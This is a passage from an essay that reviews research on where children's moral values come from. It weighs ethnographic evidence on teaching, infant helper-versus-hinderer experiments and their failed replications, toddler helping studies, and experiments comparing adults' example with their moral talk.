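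*Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* (Ramezani, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger but cruder count, based on about a million utterances from the same public archive of family talk. Adults produced 626,407 of these and children aged one to six produced 384,695. The researchers identified moral utterances using a dictionary of about 2,000 words and a program trained on human judgements of which uses were moral. Words about care and harm made up more than 95 per cent of children's moral language at age one and still dominated at six, when talk of fairness and cheating had risen to just over 10 per cent.

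Adults used "should" and "must" much more than children did. They also talked more about fairness, while children talked more about cheating and more often called something unfair than fair. Adults seem to have been recommending fairness and children complaining about unfairness. The care category is broad, however. It includes "help Carrie wash dish", and a one-year-old who says "help" is usually making a request rather than talking about care.

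Ramezani and colleagues also trained simple statistical models on the moral utterances and tested them on adults' tweets, online comments and statements of everyday norms. The models identified which texts were morally relevant, and which moral concern each expressed, better than chance. So family talk contains usable information about what counts as a moral matter. But the models learned from utterances already given moral labels based on adults' judgements, whereas a child has to do that sorting herself.

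### Is teaching rare in small-scale societies?

The American mothers explained themselves about four times an hour, on all subjects combined. Mothers elsewhere may talk to small children far less. Lancy cites a study of mothers in Caracas and Chicago who addressed anywhere from zero to 6,000 words to their three-month-old babies. The number varied with how much schooling the mothers and grandmothers had.

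Lancy thinks that teaching as schooled Westerners understand it is very rare in the historical and ethnographic record. He has reviewed that record four times, with more cases each time, and says he always reached the same conclusion. Children mostly learn by watching, playing, helping and trying things out. When the ethnographers Maretzki and Maretzki asked villagers how they taught their children, the villagers usually answered, "We don't teach them". The ethnographers saw a two-year-old girl trying to whittle bamboo with a twelve-inch blade, as her mother did.

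This conclusion may not carry over from knives to morals. A child who handles a knife badly cuts himself and learns from it. Dahl points out that hitting hurts the victim but does not directly harm the child who hits, so the child depends on other people's reactions to learn that it is wrong. The exceptions Lancy himself gives also largely concern morals. Families in Oceania give children lessons in polite speech and etiquette from about the age of five. The Papel hand an infant a snack and immediately tell him to pass it on, often to a sibling. Ngoni adults make small children give prized things to their peers and recite proverbs against meanness. A !Kung grandmother gives a very young child beads and tells her which relatives to give them to.

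Lancy doesn't count training in sharing as teaching, because he thinks children would learn to share in time anyway. That criterion is sensible for his purpose, which is to test whether humans evolved to teach because culture could not survive without it, but it doesn't suit the question of where a particular child got her values. A girl whose grandmother taught her to share at two learned it by being taught, even if she would otherwise have picked it up by six. Lancy has some evidence that children do pick such things up. In Samoa, where rank matters a great deal, children as young as six begin to recognise the marks of high rank without explicit instruction.

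### Ten hours with Aka infants

The best evidence against Lancy comes from the Aka, hunter-gatherers of central Africa, among whom one might expect very little teaching. They value personal autonomy so highly that they avoid telling others what to do, even children. For *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* (2016), Hewlett and Roulette filmed ten Aka infants aged 12 to 14 months for about an hour each, mostly while adults were relaxing in camp. They defined teaching as changing one's behaviour to help someone else learn, so shouting "snake" to warn the camp doesn't count, even if a child learns from it.

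By this definition, the infants received 11 episodes of teaching an hour. The average episode lasted 20 seconds and almost half lasted less than three seconds, which may be why anthropologists taking notes on many things at once had missed them. Hewlett, who had worked with the Aka for forty years, had not expected to find so many.

Much of this teaching concerned digging sticks and machetes, but some was moral. Adults and older children made displeased noises or moved the infant away when he hit someone, and they objected when he took too much food. Hewlett and Roulette recorded 40 events of "negative feedback" or "redirecting", though some were about dangers such as falling out of a tree. Mothers accounted for 12 of the 40, fathers for none, other adults for 17 and older children for 11. Mothers did most of the teaching about how to use tools, however. So a researcher who watched only Aka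 parents would miss most of the correction these infants received.

In ten hours of film, people gave an infant a verbal explanation only six times, and the topics listed are digging for roots and building a fire. *Development of social learning and play in BaYaka hunter-gatherers of Congo* reports that foragers in the same region used teaching at all ages to pass on abstract information, while children learned visible skills by observation and imitation. Children can observe some of morality, such as that a blow makes somebody cry, but who is owed which share of the meat is harder to see, and older children may need someone to tell them.

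Researchers' counts of teaching differ less than the conclusions they draw from them. The infants Hewlett and Roulette filmed received 3.8 minutes of teaching an hour, or about 6 per cent of the time. Lancy cites Boyette, who also used a broad definition among the Aka and found teaching in about 2 per cent of the minutes he observed. Both figures could be right, because Hewlett and Roulette filmed at a leisurely time of day and say that teaching becomes much less frequent as children grow up. Lancy takes Boyette's figure to show that teaching is rare, but a minute or so every hour for years could also be seen as quite a lot.

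### Stories and teasing questions

Families can go on talking about a child's misdeed for weeks after correcting it. Heidi Fung and Peggy Miller recorded families with small children in Taipei and Chicago and studied the stories they told about the child's past. The Taipei families often retold a misdeed with the child present, sometimes to a visitor. They named the rule the child had broken and involved the child in telling the story. The Chicago families also told stories about their children, but more often to entertain or to show the child in a good light, and they tended to play down misdeeds.

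These retellings count against the view that children rarely receive explicit moral lessons. The tantrum is over, so the child may be calm enough to listen. She hears what kind of act it was and what standard it violated, and she sees what the listeners think of it. An observer who, like Dahl's, logged only interventions in what a child was doing at that moment would probably miss most of this. Fung and Miller worked closely with a small number of mostly middle-class families, so we can't take their findings as typical of Taiwan, let alone of China. But the findings do show that some parents deliberately teach morality at home, with explicit rules, to children who are barely three.

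By contrast, Dahl notes that Jean Briggs, an anthropologist who lived with Inuit families in the Canadian Arctic, reported that they rarely corrected very young children explicitly. In her later work, Briggs described how adults instead teased children with alarming questions. An adult might playfully ask a three-year-old why she didn't kill her new baby brother, or whether she would like to leave her mother and come to live with the visitor. The adult didn't supply the answer, so the child had to work out whether the question was serious, what she felt about her brother, and how people would look at her if she said yes.

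In Briggs's interpretation, the teasing made children think about conflicts that mattered to them, such as jealousy of a baby they were also supposed to love. She bases this on close readings of a few children's encounters, and another observer might have seen more joking and less education in them. If she is right, these adults put a good deal of effort into moral upbringing while stating hardly any rules.

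### What counts as teaching

How much moral teaching children receive depends on how teaching is defined. Here are some of the cases so far, sorted in three ways. Some entries are inferences, because neither Lancy nor Hewlett and Roulette discuss every case.

| Event | Explicit instruction? | Teaching for Hewlett and Roulette? | Teaching for Lancy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aka adults make an irritated noise when an infant hits someone | No | Yes | No |
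| An American mother says that a blow will hurt the child's sister | Yes, with a reason | Yes | Probably not |
| Papel adults tell a child to pass on his snack | Yes, as a command | Yes | No |
| A Taipei family retells a misdeed and names the rule | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| An Inuit adult asks a child why she doesn't kill her brother | No | Yes, if the adult wants her to learn from it | Probably not |
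| A playmate hits back | No | No | No |

Lancy counts something as teaching only if there are signs that a lesson is under way, such as a parent announcing that it is time for the child to learn to make traps, then demonstrating, explaining and correcting. He regards scolding and punishment mostly as ways of managing a child's behaviour, since adults usually punish children for neglecting chores the children already know how to do. He also complains that, on a broad definition, a mother who gives her daughter a lump of clay is teaching, when she may only want to keep the girl busy.

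That complaint is partly fair to Hewlett and Roulette. Their definition depends on the adult's purpose, and it is hard to tell on film whether an adult wants an infant to learn not to hit or is merely annoyed. But Lancy's standard is so strict that the American mothers would hardly meet it either, since presumably none of them announced a lesson on biting. If we apply his standard to both societies, the difference he wants to explain between modern and small-scale societies largely disappears for moral teaching.

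Whether adults intend to teach matters less than either side supposes to the question of whether children get their values from them. An Aka infant who hits someone and hears people groan learns something about what they disapprove of, whether or not they meant to teach him. So Lancy's evidence counts only against the idea that adults pass on their morality by giving lessons.

### Learning from other children

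In *'Unruly' Children* (2024), the anthropologist Jing Xu reinterprets fieldnotes that Arthur and Margery Wolf collected in a Taiwanese village between 1958 and 1960. New Books Network describes the original project as the first study of ethnic Han children. It was based on behaviourism, which explains conduct by its rewards and punishments. Xu analyses the notes' systematic observations, interviews and psychological tests using close reading, social network analysis and text-processing programs, including large language models.

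Xu finds children who defied their parents' commands and broke their culture's rules. They worked out among themselves when to cooperate and when to fight, and dealt with many cases in between. In her account, siblings and peers play a large part in this. In ACYIG's *Latest Spotlight on Scholarship* (2025), she contrasts children's active learning with the usual emphasis on how parents shape them.

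Disobedience is weak evidence that children have values of their own. A boy who fights after his father has told him not to may agree that fighting is wrong and enjoy it anyway. Xu's material on how children treat one another is more relevant, because another child can teach things that a parent can't. A parent who gets hit usually scolds, whereas a playmate may hit back, cry or refuse to play. The playmate also has no authority, so his objection doesn't look like just another rule. Even in the homes Dahl studied, where the children were no older than about two and spent the visits with their mothers, siblings were the victims in 43 per cent of the cases of harm.

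Peers can also pass on what adults have taught them. The older Aka children who pulled an infant away from someone he was hitting were presumably enforcing a norm they had learned as infants. Hewlett and Roulette report that among hunter-gatherers, parents do most of the teaching in infancy and early childhood, older peers in middle childhood, and adults other than the parents in adolescence. So a child may still learn her grandparents' values from other children, even if her parents did little to teach them.

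### From what children hear to what they learn

Observers can record what was available for a child to learn from, but it is much harder to find out what the child learned and from which experiences. In Dahl's study, for example, toddlers stopped at once in 59 per cent of the cases in which they were hurting someone, against 42 per cent when they were in danger and 46 per cent when they were making a nuisance of themselves. They may have stopped more often when hurting someone because their mothers were firmer about harm, or because the victim yelled.

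Comparing families doesn't solve the problem, since children also affect their parents. A boy who bites a lot gets corrected a lot, so a researcher might find the most correction in the families with the most biting even if correction works. Essler and Paulus, in *Caregivers’ Moral Reasoning Predicts Young Children’s Aggressive, Prosocial, and Moral Development*, studied caregivers' reactions to misdeeds as they occurred in daily life and found that reactions such as reprimands and physical interventions predicted distress and anger in the child afterwards. That helps to establish which came first. But the link in their title between caregivers' reasoning and children's development is harder to interpret, because parents who reason calmly may also have calmer children to reason with, or may have passed on a calm temperament.

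The Aka infants apparently heard no moral explanations in ten hours, yet the adults around them share between half and four-fifths of the food they acquire. Perhaps children don't need to hear reasons in infancy to become generous, though these infants were barely a year old and may have heard plenty of reasons later. No one gave Aka and American children the same test of moral competence, so we don't know whether the two upbringings produced the same result.

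Researchers need experiments to separate causes that always occur together at home. Dahl describes an experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues in which preschoolers saw an adult forbid an action they had never seen before. For some children, the action caused a puppet pain, and for others it only made a box produce a sound. The children who had seen the puppet in pain treated the action as a moral wrong. The others treated it as a breach of convention or as nothing wrong, although an adult had forbidden it in both cases.

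## Experiments with infants and toddlers: what appears before instruction

The preschoolers who saw the puppet in pain had already lived through three or four years of scolding, stories and fights over toys, so the experiment couldn't show where their concern for it came from. To find out what appears before instruction, psychologists have tested babies too young to follow a spoken rule. Babies can't answer interview questions, so experimenters infer what they think from what they reach for, how long they look at something and, once they can walk, whom they help.

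### The helper and the hinderer

The best-known of these experiments is a puppet show. A wooden shape with large eyes, the "climber", tries to get up a steep hill and slides back. In one scene, a second shape, the "helper", comes up from behind on the climber's next attempt and pushes it to the top. In the other scene, a third shape, the "hinderer", comes down from above and pushes it to the bottom. The baby watches the two scenes in turn until it loses interest. An experimenter then offers the baby the helper and the hinderer and notes which one the baby reaches for.

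In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) reported that 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. If babies chose at random, a result this lopsided would turn up once or twice in a million experiments. When the climber was a lifeless object without eyes, babies showed no preference between the shape that pushed it up and the one that pushed it down.

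The researchers were fairly careful in their claims. In a passage Goldman quotes in Scientific American, they wrote that the babies' choices had "one crucial component of genuine moral judgements", because the babies had no stake in what happened to the climber. Hamlin later went further in *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers*, arguing for an innate "moral core" that stays essentially intact throughout life and limits how later experience can shape a person's morality. This is a form of moral nativism, the view that people are born with part of their morality.

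Other psychologists soon proposed a simpler explanation. The climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, and babies may just like bouncing. When Scarf and colleagues made it bounce at the bottom instead, babies preferred the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the climber in their version did not keep looking toward the top, so the babies may not have understood what it was trying to do.

Two later studies did not reproduce Hamlin's findings, even with her help. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to reproduce a related show in which a puppet struggles to open a box. In the original study, 75 per cent of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper, but neither attempt found a reliable preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill-climbing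 show using animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin. Exactly half of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

Small experiments can fail by chance, so a consortium called ManyBabies ran a large one. The laboratories agreed on the procedure and analysis before collecting data. Lucca and colleagues (2025) report in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants. Of these, 567 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months provided usable data. Of those who saw the climber, 49.34 per cent chose the helper. Of those who saw a lifeless object instead, 55.85 per cent chose the shape that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50 per cent.

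If about half of the 567 infants saw the climber, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points either way, so the true rate of choosing the helper under these conditions is unlikely to be much above 55 per cent. In the original experiment, 26 of the 28 babies, or 93 per cent, chose the helper. Almost half of the infants tested in the newer study were not included in the analysis, which is a lot even for research with babies, but there is no obvious reason why those infants would have been more likely to choose the helper.

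Hamlin, a member of the original team, co-wrote the replication, which concludes that the preference in the hill experiment is weaker than the 2007 results suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist. She has not given up the broader idea, though, and some researchers think the method is at fault. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a 2026 experiment that adapted a different scene, involving a ball, and found that infants looked longer at helpers. The paper suggests that the ball scene may produce a larger effect than the hill, and that looking time may be a more sensitive measure than a single grab.

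That may be right, but a new scene and a new measure also give a weak effect more opportunities to appear by chance. In the same paper, infants had trouble with characters who behaved inconsistently. That is a serious limitation, because nearly everyone a baby knows is inconsistent. A brother who hands over the ball at breakfast may take it away at lunch. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, the consortium's review of its first decade, reports that some findings about infants have replicated well and others haven't, and that larger samples alone can't fix the limitations of current methods.

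### Five days old

The boldest claim since the failed replication comes from Geraci (2025), *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, a study that Hamlin led with Alessandra Geraci. Five-day-old babies saw two looping videos side by side. In the first experiment, one figure approached another in one video and avoided it in the other. In the second and third, a figure helped in one video and hindered in the other. The newborns looked longer at the friendly version in all three experiments, but only when the figures interacted socially. Hamlin told the University of British Columbia that these babies have almost no experience of the social world.

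A five-day-old baby can hardly have learned that helping is good, so this design is much better than the hill experiment at ruling out instruction. But it gives weaker evidence that the babies judged anything, because a long look doesn't have to mean approval. Adults stare at car crashes, and researchers often take a baby's long look as a sign of surprise. The control videos are also less reassuring than they seem, because a preference is harder to detect in babies who are watching less. BPS Research Digest (2025) notes that the newborns spent less time overall looking at these videos, perhaps because less was going on, and this could have affected the results.

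The case for an inborn moral sense is therefore much weaker than it was, and the hill experiment does not prove that babies prefer helpers. It is still plausible that young infants, perhaps even newborns, can distinguish some helpful interactions from unhelpful ones and find the helpful ones more interesting to watch. Other laboratories need to repeat the newborn study before anyone relies on it, since the hill result looked at least as solid in 2007.

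### Toddlers and the dropped pen

The evidence on helping is stronger, because toddlers often help in front of the experimenter. In the standard task, an adult at a desk drops a pen and cannot reach it. More than 80 per cent of 153 American one-year-olds in a racially and economically mixed sample helped an adult retrieve things in this way. Warneken (2015) describes an experiment in which slightly older children pointed to warn an adult who was about to go for something unpleasant because she wrongly believed it was the thing she wanted. The children seem to have been thinking about what she wanted, which a habit of fetching things would not require.

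But parents had been in the room during nearly all the early experiments, so the toddlers may have been trying to please them. Warneken and Tomasello (2013), in *Parental Presence and Encouragement Do Not Influence Helping in Young Children*, tested this with German two-year-olds. In the first phase, the parent encouraged the child to help, watched silently or waited outside. In the second phase, the parent was absent and the child had nine chances to help, each of which meant leaving an attractive toy, such as a pool full of balls. In a second experiment, the researchers put a low barrier between the toy and the desk, and replaced the parent with a woman who either ordered the child to pick up the pen or pointed out the problem and asked whether he wanted to help.

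Warneken and Tomasello had earlier used the same two-phase design to study rewards in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008). Each time a child helped, they gave the child a toy cube, offered praise, or took the object without a word, depending on the child's group. The cubes were valuable because they worked a machine that jingled.

| Age and number of children | What happened in the first phase | Chances to help that children took in the second phase |
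|---|---|---|
| 24 months (36) | Parent encouraged the child | 84% |
| | Parent watched silently | 89% |
| | Parent was absent | 92% |
| 24 months (48) | A woman ordered the child to help | 65% |
| | A woman asked the child to help | 75% |
| | Nobody intervened | 72% |
| 20 months (36) | Child received a cube for helping | 53% |
| | Child received praise | 81% |
| | Child received no response | 89% |

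Two-year-olds clearly don't need a parent in the room to help. They often stopped what they were doing to help a stranger who, in the second experiment, neither looked at them nor asked for anything. Whether encouragement makes no difference is less certain. With 12 or 16 children in a group, two averages can easily differ by ten points by chance, so the experiments could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. There are small hints of both. Children who received orders reached the required five acts of help in slightly fewer attempts than children left alone (5.1 against 6.2), but the only three children who later stopped helping altogether had also received orders.

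Children also had to help five times before they could enter the second phase. The percentages therefore leave out about one in five of the first-phase participants and describe only toddlers who were already willing to help. In the first 2013 experiment, roughly equal numbers dropped out whether or not their parents encouraged them, which suggests that encouragement did little to get reluctant children to help.

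Warneken and Tomasello acknowledge a larger limitation. They varied what adults did for only a few minutes, after the children had already had two years to learn from adults. A toddler who had learned at home to hand people their things would help just as much with his mother out of the room. Warneken and Tomasello think this explanation is unlikely, because theories of how children internalise norms usually describe a process that takes many years. But a child might learn a simple habit of handing things over much faster than a general norm of helpfulness.

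### What rewards do

The children who had received cubes helped much less once the cubes stopped. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect, in which people rewarded for an activity they enjoy lose interest in it when the rewards end. In a well-known 1973 experiment, preschoolers who liked drawing lost some interest in it after drawing to earn a reward. Warneken and Tomasello infer that the toddlers must have had their own motive to help, since a reward can't undermine a motive that isn't there.

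A simpler reading is that the children had learned to expect a cube and stopped helping when it didn't come. The experimenter had offered it before each act and told them "For this, you get a cube". Heyes notes that rats and pigeons keep up a habit longer after rewards stop if the rewards were occasional, and these children had received one every time. Yet the praised children also lost their reward in the second phase and went on helping, so disappointment can't fully explain the result unless toddlers care far less about praise than about cubes.

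Even on the simpler reading, rewards did not build a lasting habit of helping. Warneken and Tomasello discuss a similar finding by Fabes and colleagues, that rewards increased schoolchildren's helping at the time but reduced it afterwards, particularly among children whose mothers reported relying on rewards. But overjustification requires that a child already have some enthusiasm for helping. Warneken and Tomasello allow that rewards might benefit children with little inclination to help, and that encouragement might be necessary for those who are too shy.

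### Encouragement at thirteen months and at two years

Dahl and colleagues got a different result in 2017 with younger children. They gave 69 infants aged 13 to 18 months a series of simple chances to help, and encouraged and praised half of the infants. Among those under 15 months, the infants who received this support helped about twice as often as the others. They also helped more on several later occasions when the adult no longer encouraged them. The support had no effect on the older infants.

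These findings fit together if encouragement matters most while a child is first learning to help. A 13-month-old may not see that the woman at the desk wants the pen, or may not know that she would like him to hand it to her. An adult who says "can you give it to her?" shows him what to do. By two he knows, and being told adds little. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that instruction could be useful where a child has trouble spotting the problem or working out how to solve it. On this view, the child already wants to help, and the adult teaches him how. Dahl's result is equally compatible with the possibility that encouragement makes helping more fun, and so creates some of the motive too.

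We can't assume that what a 14-month-old does in a laboratory owes nothing to adults. Caregivers begin asking babies for help months before the first birthday, and some, like the Papel, also tell infants to share, although Warneken and Tomasello argued in 2008 that 14-month-olds had had very few opportunities to be urged to help. Parents also make such requests of older toddlers. In *Early socialization of prosocial behavior*, Waugh, Brownell and Pollock (2015) asked parents to do a household chore with their 18- or 24-month-olds, and the parents encouraged them partly by requesting the particular actions that the job needed.

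### Fruit for a stranger

In an experiment published in 2020, Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff tested whether 19-month-olds would help an adult even when that meant giving up something they wanted. The adult dropped a piece of fruit that the child could reach and he could not. With one group he strained to get it back, and 58 per cent of the children gave it to him. With the other he showed no interest in it, and 4 per cent did. The researchers repeated the experiment just before the children's usual snack time, when they were probably hungry. This time 37 per cent handed over the fruit when the adult tried to get it, and none did when he showed no interest.

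The toddlers' generosity varied partly with their family background. Children with siblings gave more, as did children from Latino and Asian households, whose cultures tend to stress people's ties to one another. If the families' way of life explains these differences, the children must have learned from ordinary experience, such as eating from shared dishes or having an older sister who passes them things, because a 19-month-old is far too young to follow a lesson about interdependence. The cultural difference later inspired a study of whether AI systems can learn such values by watching people.

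Researchers also found a cultural difference in helping when they compared 43 infants in and around York with 39 in the rural Masindi district of Uganda. The British mothers used a wider range of techniques to get their babies to help, while the Ugandan mothers more often simply expected them to. At 18 months, the Ugandan infants were more likely to help an adult in need, and often helped more quickly.

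Neither comparison proves social learning, because families from different cultures differ in other ways, including how used their toddlers are to strangers. Genes could contribute to differences between groups of families, though they don't easily explain why siblings matter. The American samples were also small once divided by background. But social learning is the most natural explanation. It undermines a common inference from the pen experiments, that behaviour which precedes moral lessons must also precede social influence, because adults can shape what a child does for other people well before they can explain why she should do it.

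### Early, innate and moral

The age at which a trait appears doesn't show whether it is innate or learned. Newborns prefer to listen to the language their mothers spoke during pregnancy because they learned its rhythm in the womb, while beards appear only at puberty but aren't learned. To show that helping is innate in any strong sense, researchers would need evidence that it develops in much the same way across very different upbringings. Toddlers in both Masindi and York helped, which is some evidence for a common disposition. They differed in how much they helped, so the disposition evidently leaves room for upbringing to have an effect.

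Early kindness may not be moral either. A toddler who hands back a pen may want the woman to have it because she needs it, or he may enjoy joining in with what adults do. He would presumably hand it back just as readily if she were using it to do something wrong. Young chimpanzees also help people reach things, and few would say they believe that people ought to help. A baby who prefers a helper could be choosing a useful companion without disapproving of the hinderer. It would be stronger evidence of morality if the baby thought the hinderer had done wrong, or felt bound by the same standard herself. But the toddlers Dahl filmed at home, who were the same age as many of these helpful ones, regularly hit and bit their siblings.

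Researchers can rule out learning more easily by testing younger babies, but younger babies give cruder responses, such as a glance at a moving shape, that are harder to call moral. A child who can say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it has already spent years among people who object to being hit, so learning is harder to rule out.

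## Experiments on example, preaching and explanation

Adults at home usually show, tell and explain all at once, but experimenters can separate the three for fifteen minutes. They have some children watch an adult give something away and others hear a speech about giving, then leave each child alone with something to give.

### Words against deeds

Several of these experiments used a bowling game. Rosenhan and White (1966), in *Observation and Rehearsal as Determinants of Prosocial Behavior*, had fourth and fifth graders play it once with an adult and once alone. Whenever the adult won gift certificates, the adult gave half to a charity. None of the children who hadn't seen an adult donate gave anything when they played alone. Those who did give when alone were mainly children who had already given in front of the adult.

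In experiments published in 1970, James Bryan and Nancy Walbek studied what children do when an adult says one thing about giving and does another. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Bryan, 1968) reports an earlier experiment of this kind with 38 boys and 53 girls. The adult either donated gift certificates to the needy or refused to, and also talked in one of three ways, which made six conditions.

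| | Adult urges charity | Adult urges greed | Adult chats about other things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult donates | Words match deeds | Words contradict deeds | Deeds only |
| Adult refuses to donate | Words contradict deeds | Words match deeds | Deeds only |

The children then played alone and could donate what they had won. More of them donated if they had seen the adult donate. The speeches made no difference, whether or not they matched what the adult did. The amounts donated did not differ reliably between the conditions.

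In the 1970 experiments, Bryan and Walbek also looked at what children said about giving, and the adult's words did affect that. Children who had heard an adult urge generosity tended to urge it themselves, even when the adult had kept everything and they had done the same. A child can apparently learn from a hypocritical adult both to urge generosity and to keep everything. This is a reason for caution about interviews, since a child who speaks well about sharing may have learned mainly how people speak about it.

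In some early experiments, what adults said seems to have led children to give more than example alone did. Blake, Corbit and colleagues (2016), in *Give as I give*, review the early experiments and find that children who saw an adult give away more than half still gave less than half themselves, on average, with two exceptions. In one, the adult kept telling the children that they "should" give. In the other, the children heard an experimenter praise the adult for giving so much.

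What adults said also affected how generously children rewarded themselves. In *Preaching and Practicing*, Rosenhan, Frederick and Burrowes (1967) varied whether an adult taught a strict or a lenient standard for self-reward and whether the adult kept to it. Children followed the strict standard most closely when the adult both taught and practised it, and the teaching seems to have had more effect than the practice. One possible reason is that a child who watches an adult take a small reward can't tell whether the adult is following a rule or just being modest, unless the adult states the rule.

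Even the choice between a noun and a verb may affect how much children help. SRCD's *Choice of Words Matters* (2014) describes two experiments with about 150 children aged three to six, in which an adult talked about choosing either "to help" or "to be helpers". The children who heard the noun helped more. Emily Foster-Hanson and colleagues later found that the noun can backfire when a child tries to help and fails, perhaps because failing then reflects on what kind of person she is.

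### A generous parent in Boston and in Andhra Pradesh

The children in the bowling game were American, and the adult was usually a stranger. Blake and colleagues tested children aged three to eight with their own parents, 163 in Boston parks and 154 in farming villages in the Indian region of Andhra Pradesh. Parents in the villages tend to emphasise obedience to elders, while American parents tend to emphasise a child's autonomy.

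The researchers gave each parent ten sweets and privately asked some to give away nine and others one in front of their child. In a control group, the parents chose behind a screen. Each child then got ten sweets and divided them behind the screen, where nobody could see.

| What the child did | Boston | Andhra Pradesh |
|---|---|---|
| Gave exactly one sweet after a stingy parent | 25% | 43% |
| Gave exactly one sweet with no example to follow | 2% | 0% |
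| Gave more than five after a generous parent | 7% | 43% |
| Gave more than five with no example to follow | 8% | 7% |

A stingy example from a parent reduced giving in both places, but a generous one increased it only in India, where 29 per cent of the children who saw a parent give away nine sweets gave away exactly nine themselves. Without an example, children in the two places gave about the same amount, so the difference was not because the Indian children were more generous to begin with.

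The American children readily followed a parent when that let them keep more sweets, but declined to when it meant giving most of them away. This is closer to self-interest than to moral autonomy, although they may also have been following a principle. Blake and colleagues cite evidence that American children as young as three recognise an equal split as the norm for sharing, and giving away nine sweets out of ten goes well beyond that norm. Nobody in the experiment modelled giving five, so we don't know whether the Boston children would have copied a parent who shared equally.

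*Learned Generosity?*, a 2015 field experiment with nearly 150 children aged three to five and their parents, fits this reading. When the researchers measured parents and children separately, they found no correlation between how much a parent shared and how much their child did. But children who learned what an adult had chosen tended to move towards that choice, unless they had already split things equally.

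The most surprising result is that neither kind of parent reliably influenced three- and four-year-olds in the Indian villages, since copying might be expected to be strongest in the youngest children and to fade as they learn to think for themselves. The influence appeared at five and six. Blake and colleagues point out that children there start school at about that age, and suggest that teachers may encourage generosity. If so, children may have to learn that they ought to follow a parent's generous example.

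The two places differ in wealth, schooling and much else, so the experiment can't show that obedience explains the difference in results. The parents were also acting on instructions, so a Boston seven-year-old who had watched his mother share sweets for years may well have found it odd that she suddenly gave away nine, and relied on what he already knew of her. Most parents in both places (83 per cent in Boston and 73 per cent in India) said that children learn to share from their parents.

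### Talk about giving at home

Outside the laboratory, the balance between talk and example looks quite different. *Raising Charitable Children* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used a national American survey that covered the same families in 2002–03 and again in 2007–08. Children said whether they had given any of their own money to a church or charity in the past year, "if only a few pennies". The main caregiver, usually the mother, said whether she ever talked to the child about giving, and the survey separately recorded what the parents gave. About seven in ten children gave, and similar shares of parents talked about giving and gave to charity.

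Children whose parents talked about giving were 13.5 percentage points more likely to give, and children whose parents gave were 6.2 points more likely. These gaps could arise because generous families both talk about giving more and give more. The researchers therefore surveyed about 900 children twice, five years apart, and looked at how each child's giving had changed. A child's chance of giving rose by about 13 points if the parents had started talking about giving between the surveys, but didn't change if the parents had started giving.

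Comparing a child with himself removes everything about him and his family that stays the same, but not what changes. He may become more generous because of a teacher or a friend, and his parents may respond to that. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues show that, in a large sample, the estimate approaches

β + π₁σ²_θ / [(π₁² + π₂²)σ²_θ + σ²_u]

where β is the true effect of talk. The symbol π₁ stands for how much more parents talk to a child when he has become more generous for other reasons, and π₂ for how much more they talk to him when his sibling has. The variance σ²_θ measures how much children's generosity shifts in this way, and σ²_u how much parents' talk varies at random. The denominator is always positive, so the error has the same sign as π₁.

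Suppose a boy comes home from Sunday school eager to give away his pocket money. His mother may decide she needn't say more about giving and talk about homework instead. Then π₁ is negative, and the true effect of talk is larger than 13 points. Or his eagerness may start a conversation about giving. Then π₁ is positive, and the true effect is smaller than 13 points, because his generosity caused some of the talk.

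Comparisons between siblings were inconclusive. When the researchers compared brothers and sisters at the same time, the effect of talk fell to 2.7 points and could easily have been zero. When they compared how much each sibling had changed, the estimate was negative, but it was very imprecise and rested on only 144 pairs. Only about 13 per cent of parents talked to one child about giving and not the other, so few families could inform these comparisons.

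Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues reconcile the estimates by assuming that parents talk less when others are already encouraging their children to give, and talk more to whichever child has fallen behind. On those assumptions, talk raises the chance of giving by at least 13 percentage points. If parents talk more as their children become keener, the effect could be zero. The assumptions are reasonable for busy parents, but some parents may talk more about giving because their child is already interested. The survey's question about talk is also broad enough to cover both a father who explains what a food bank does and one who tells his daughter to put a dollar in the collection plate.

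The study may have found no overall effect of example because children often don't see their parents give. In the bowling game, the adult donates in front of the child. At home, parents may give by cheque or card, and the child learns of it only if someone mentions it. Example did have an effect in one group, girls who were not African American, whose chance of giving rose by 14 percentage points when their parents gave. But the researchers estimated the effects of talk and example in four groups, which made it more likely that a result like this would appear by chance.

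### Copying aggression

Psychologists first became interested in modelling largely because of bad examples. In 1961 Albert Bandura, Dorothea Ross and Sheila Ross tested 72 nursery-school children in California. A third watched an adult attack a large inflatable doll, hitting it with a mallet, kicking it and shouting. Another third watched an adult play quietly, and the rest saw no adult. The experimenters then frustrated all the children by letting them start playing with some attractive toys and stopping them, and took them to a room with a doll and a mallet. Many of those who had seen the attack copied its peculiar details, including the adult's phrases, but the other children hardly ever did.

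In a later experiment, Bandura showed children a film of such an attack with different endings. Children who saw the attacker punished copied him less than the others did. But when Bandura offered all the children treats for showing what the man had done, the difference largely disappeared. The children who had not copied him had learned the acts anyway, so a child who doesn't copy an adult right away may still have learned the behavior.

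These experiments show that children can learn aggressive acts by watching, but they are weaker evidence that children come to think aggression is acceptable. The doll is a toy designed to be knocked over, and a four-year-old could reasonably have thought the adult was demonstrating a game. Hitting a doll also hurts nobody, so we can't tell from these experiments how many of the children would have done the same to a playmate who cried.

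Bad behaviour evidently doesn't stop children from imitating someone. Matti Wilks and colleagues tested this in their 2018 paper, *Children imitate antisocial in-group members*, by setting a model's conduct against membership of the child's own group. It doesn't follow that children adopt the bad behaviour itself, because a boy can copy how the class bully ties his shoes without bullying anyone.

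### From one act to a rule

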